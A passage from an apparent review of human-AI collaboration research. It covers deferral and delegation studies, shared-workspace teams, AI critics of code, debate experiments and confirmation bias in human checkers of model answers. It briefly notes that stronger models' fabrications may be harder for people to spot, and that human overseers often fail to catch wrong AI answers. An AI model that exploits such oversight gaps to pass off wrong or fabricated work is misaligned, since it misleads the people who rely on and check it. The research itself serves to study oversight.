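| All | 1,000 | 901 | 780 | – | 916 |

The person is about 12 points less accurate than the AI overall, but deferring uncertain cases to them raises accuracy from 90.1% to 91.6% and takes up only a tenth of their time. The gain is the share of cases deferred multiplied by how much more accurate the person is than the AI on those cases, here 10% × 15 points = 1.5 points. A better AI leaves fewer uncertain cases, so the gain shrinks even if the person stays just as good at them.

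The radiology study in the section on advice proposed an arrangement like this but didn't test it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) have since tested one on fact-checking. They first measured how accurately online participants classified statements at each level of GPT-4o's confidence. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI, mainly because they trusted their own opinion too much. The best design therefore let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people along with the AI's assessment.

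The researchers then tested five designs with participants, and each design's accuracy was within 1.6 points of their prediction. Deferral did better than full automation, but on the uncertain cases people did about as well without the AI's assessment as with it, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases. When people had to make every decision, showing them the assessments helped, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as exact probabilities.

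In a 2026 revision, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best design would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. It would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before. They calculated this from how laypeople responded to GPT-4o's assessments. Professional fact-checkers might contribute more.

Choosing one partner for each case also wastes the other's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task that has four possible answers, where the AI gets one clue and the expert gets another. If each clue rules out two answers and each partner guesses between the remaining two, each is right half the time. At least one is right 75% of the time if their guesses are independent. Even a perfect deferral rule can't exceed 75%, but someone who saw both clues would always be right.

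An organisation using deferral also has to decide how many errors it can accept. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts evaluate a sample of the AI's answers, then automating as much as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. The stricter the limit, the more answers experts have to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, they would have to check about 300 at random and find no errors.

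People can also set the rule themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, people decide in advance when to trust the AI, which then handles those cases alone. This suits a website with millions of posts, too many for people to review individually. It is also consistent with the 2026 review described earlier, which found that dividing the work in advance was associated with better results.

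### Who delegates better, people or AI?

In delegation, one partner decides what to hand over to the other. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared how well people and an AI do this. Participants sorted 100 photographs into categories and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. Some of them could hand any photograph to an image classifier, and they knew how accurate it was overall. In another condition, the classifier handed a photograph to a person whenever its own confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone:

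| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Always using whichever partner was right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate would have done better by handing every photograph to the AI. They handed over fewer than a fifth of the difficult photographs, and were no more likely to delegate the hardest ones than the moderately hard ones. The AI's rule for delegating to people achieved most of the possible improvement, and the combined result was worse than the AI's alone for only 3 of its 146 human partners. However, the researchers calculated the combined results afterwards, from people who had classified all 100 photographs, and people who receive only the hard ones might become frustrated or try harder.

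Reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain the difference. In a follow-up with 453 people, the researchers automatically delegated every photograph that a participant wasn't certain about. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher than when people delegated freely, but it only matched that of the AI alone. The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), concludes that people couldn't judge their own ability well enough. They had some sense of it, as they were right 87% of the time when they felt certain and 43% when they felt least certain. The classifier's estimate of its own accuracy was much better, at 76.9 correct out of 100 photographs compared with an actual 77.

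A language model's confidence is not always a good guide to when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with over 420 people on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model got 68.9% of the questions right, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two would have scored 77.8%. Deferring to people based on the model's confidence scored only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

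The model's uncertainty was also a poor reason to ask a person. On the questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and people got 28.4%. Handing questions to a person helps only if the person is better at those questions, and questions that are hard for the AI may be even harder for people.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split these hard questions into parts and ask people only about the parts it was unsure of. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required a web search, but it did not improve on spotting deception. The researchers suspect that splitting up a conversation drew attention to its topic and away from whether the speaker was lying. These figures come from 122 test questions across eight datasets, so each is very uncertain.

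People can sometimes delegate well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly when they could switch to an AI's answer, compared with just over a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. If the result holds, it is a clear case of a much weaker partner improving a stronger one. The size of the advantage is hard to accept without a replication, however, because only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI answers on offer. If picking the better AI answer every time gives about 75%, as the paper reports, people must have chosen between the two almost perfectly and also been right nearly every time they overruled both.

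Delegation by AI also creates problems for the people who receive the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that systems such as ride-hailing software, which already assigns and times people's work, don't take human welfare into account. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, says an agent should consider a person's workload and satisfaction before passing on a task. If the AI keeps all the easy cases, newcomers may have nothing suitable to practise on.

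### Working on the same thing together

Often nobody decides in advance who does what. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied this with 2,234 people who made advertisements for a think tank. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The AI could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace. Participants had 40 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was human.

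People paired with the AI produced 50% more ads per worker than people paired with each other. But a human–AI team has only one worker, so each team produced about 25% fewer ads than a human pair. The AI therefore replaced part of a second person's output, and the employer paid to run the model instead of paying a second wage. It might also have added nothing to what the first person would have produced alone, since two people can slow each other down. The experiment didn't test people or the AI alone, so it can't measure augmentation or synergy.

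On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the human–AI teams' text 0.33 points higher than the human pairs' and their images 0.13 points lower. The researchers then ran a sample of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. Neither group's ads performed significantly better.

People left about 58% of the text work to the AI, compared with an average of 50% when they worked with another person. Those who delegated more got better text but no better images, as one would expect if the AI was good at writing and worse at choosing pictures. However, participants chose how much to delegate, so something else about them could explain the link.

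The AI teams' ads were also more alike, especially when people delegated more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a similar result from other research by Fügener and colleagues. AI advice made individuals more accurate but caused them to lose some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. Groups of people who had used the AI were then far less effective than groups who hadn't. A company that scores each ad or answer separately would miss this drawback.

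Adding people to a team can also create work that nobody takes on. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* simulated data-analysis teams, and an AI alone scored 0.71 out of 1. The score was 0.68 or 0.69 with one simulated colleague and 0.63 with two. When the three-member teams first wrote down who knew what and agreed who had to approve certain steps, their score rose by 0.13, to about 0.76.

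More than half of that gain only made up for what the team had lost by growing, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that the organised team beat the AI alone. All the participants also ran on the same model with different instructions, so there was no real capability gap between them. The study is best read as a test of how to organise a team, and it provides little evidence about what a real expert would contribute.

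### Checking work you couldn't have done

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku follows the rules, and a programmer can run tests on code they couldn't have written. The capability gap matters less for such tasks, because the person needs only enough skill to check. A legal argument or a diagnosis is harder to check, since a wrong one may look just like a right one. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that this problem grows as AI improves, because a stronger model's fabrications are more sophisticated and less obvious. The paper offers no data, but the argument is plausible.

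One solution is to have an AI look for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. They only had to judge whether the bugs it reported were real.

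Another approach is to let the person hear arguments for both sides. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74% after hearing from a single adviser.

That comparison favors debate more than everyday use would, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and always trusting it would have given only 50% accuracy. A real AI is usually right, so a person who always accepts its answer does quite well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore tested people with a model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time, and told them it was right most of the time.

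In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and an invented language, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half had also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

When the model's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases, or about 38%. The overall score implies that they ended up wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. By the override rule, people with these rates can improve on a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer at some point in the conversation. In most of the others, people noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from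 its replies. A more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to notice.

The other experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after reading GPT-4's answer. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also gave them a list of points to check. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research without any AI scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106, though ten people are too few to conclude much from.

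The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. This is a serious objection to relying on human checkers, because a reviewer usually knows the AI's conclusion before starting. As of 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which such a method, with human judges and a modern leading model, beat simply consulting the model.

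They also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. The pairs may have succeeded because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions people can.

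### Explanations, and prompts to think first

Explaining an AI's answers doesn't always help people reject the wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

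*Why not both?* (2023) extended this work and found that the AI helped mostly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. This suggests that stating the model's confidence, if it is accurate, may be more useful than giving an explanation, which people can check only if they have the relevant knowledge.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. The 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs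 than others did. A company that relies on user ratings might therefore remove the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

A newer study by Xu and colleagues had less encouraging results. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in 122. Seeing an alternative mainly helped people accept the model's answer when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on those questions but by only 5 where the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

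### What the AI can do for a weaker user

Most of these methods change what the person sees or does, not how the AI behaves. But an AI can also indicate when it is unsure, ask for missing facts, and adjust its help to the user's level, much as the compatible chess engines left their partners easier positions.

The evidence is strongest for having the AI state its uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The researchers wrote the uncertainty into the answers themselves. A real model would produce the same benefit only if it expressed uncertainty at the right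 times, which GPT-5-mini often failed to do in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Asking users for missing facts should help an AI with incomplete requests like those in Chang and colleagues' experiment. They didn't test a model that asked, though, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Too many questions could also put people off.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, but it accepts reliance the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. Its October 2025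 version also tells them to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Neither document reports a test of whether this conduct makes users more accurate or more skilled. The closest evidence comes from the Turkish school experiment, where the tutoring assistant prevented most of the harm to exam results but brought no gain over practising without AI. The experiment also shows why the guidance on learning is hard to apply. When a student types "what's the answer?", the request shows what they want now, but the model may have no information about an exam next week.
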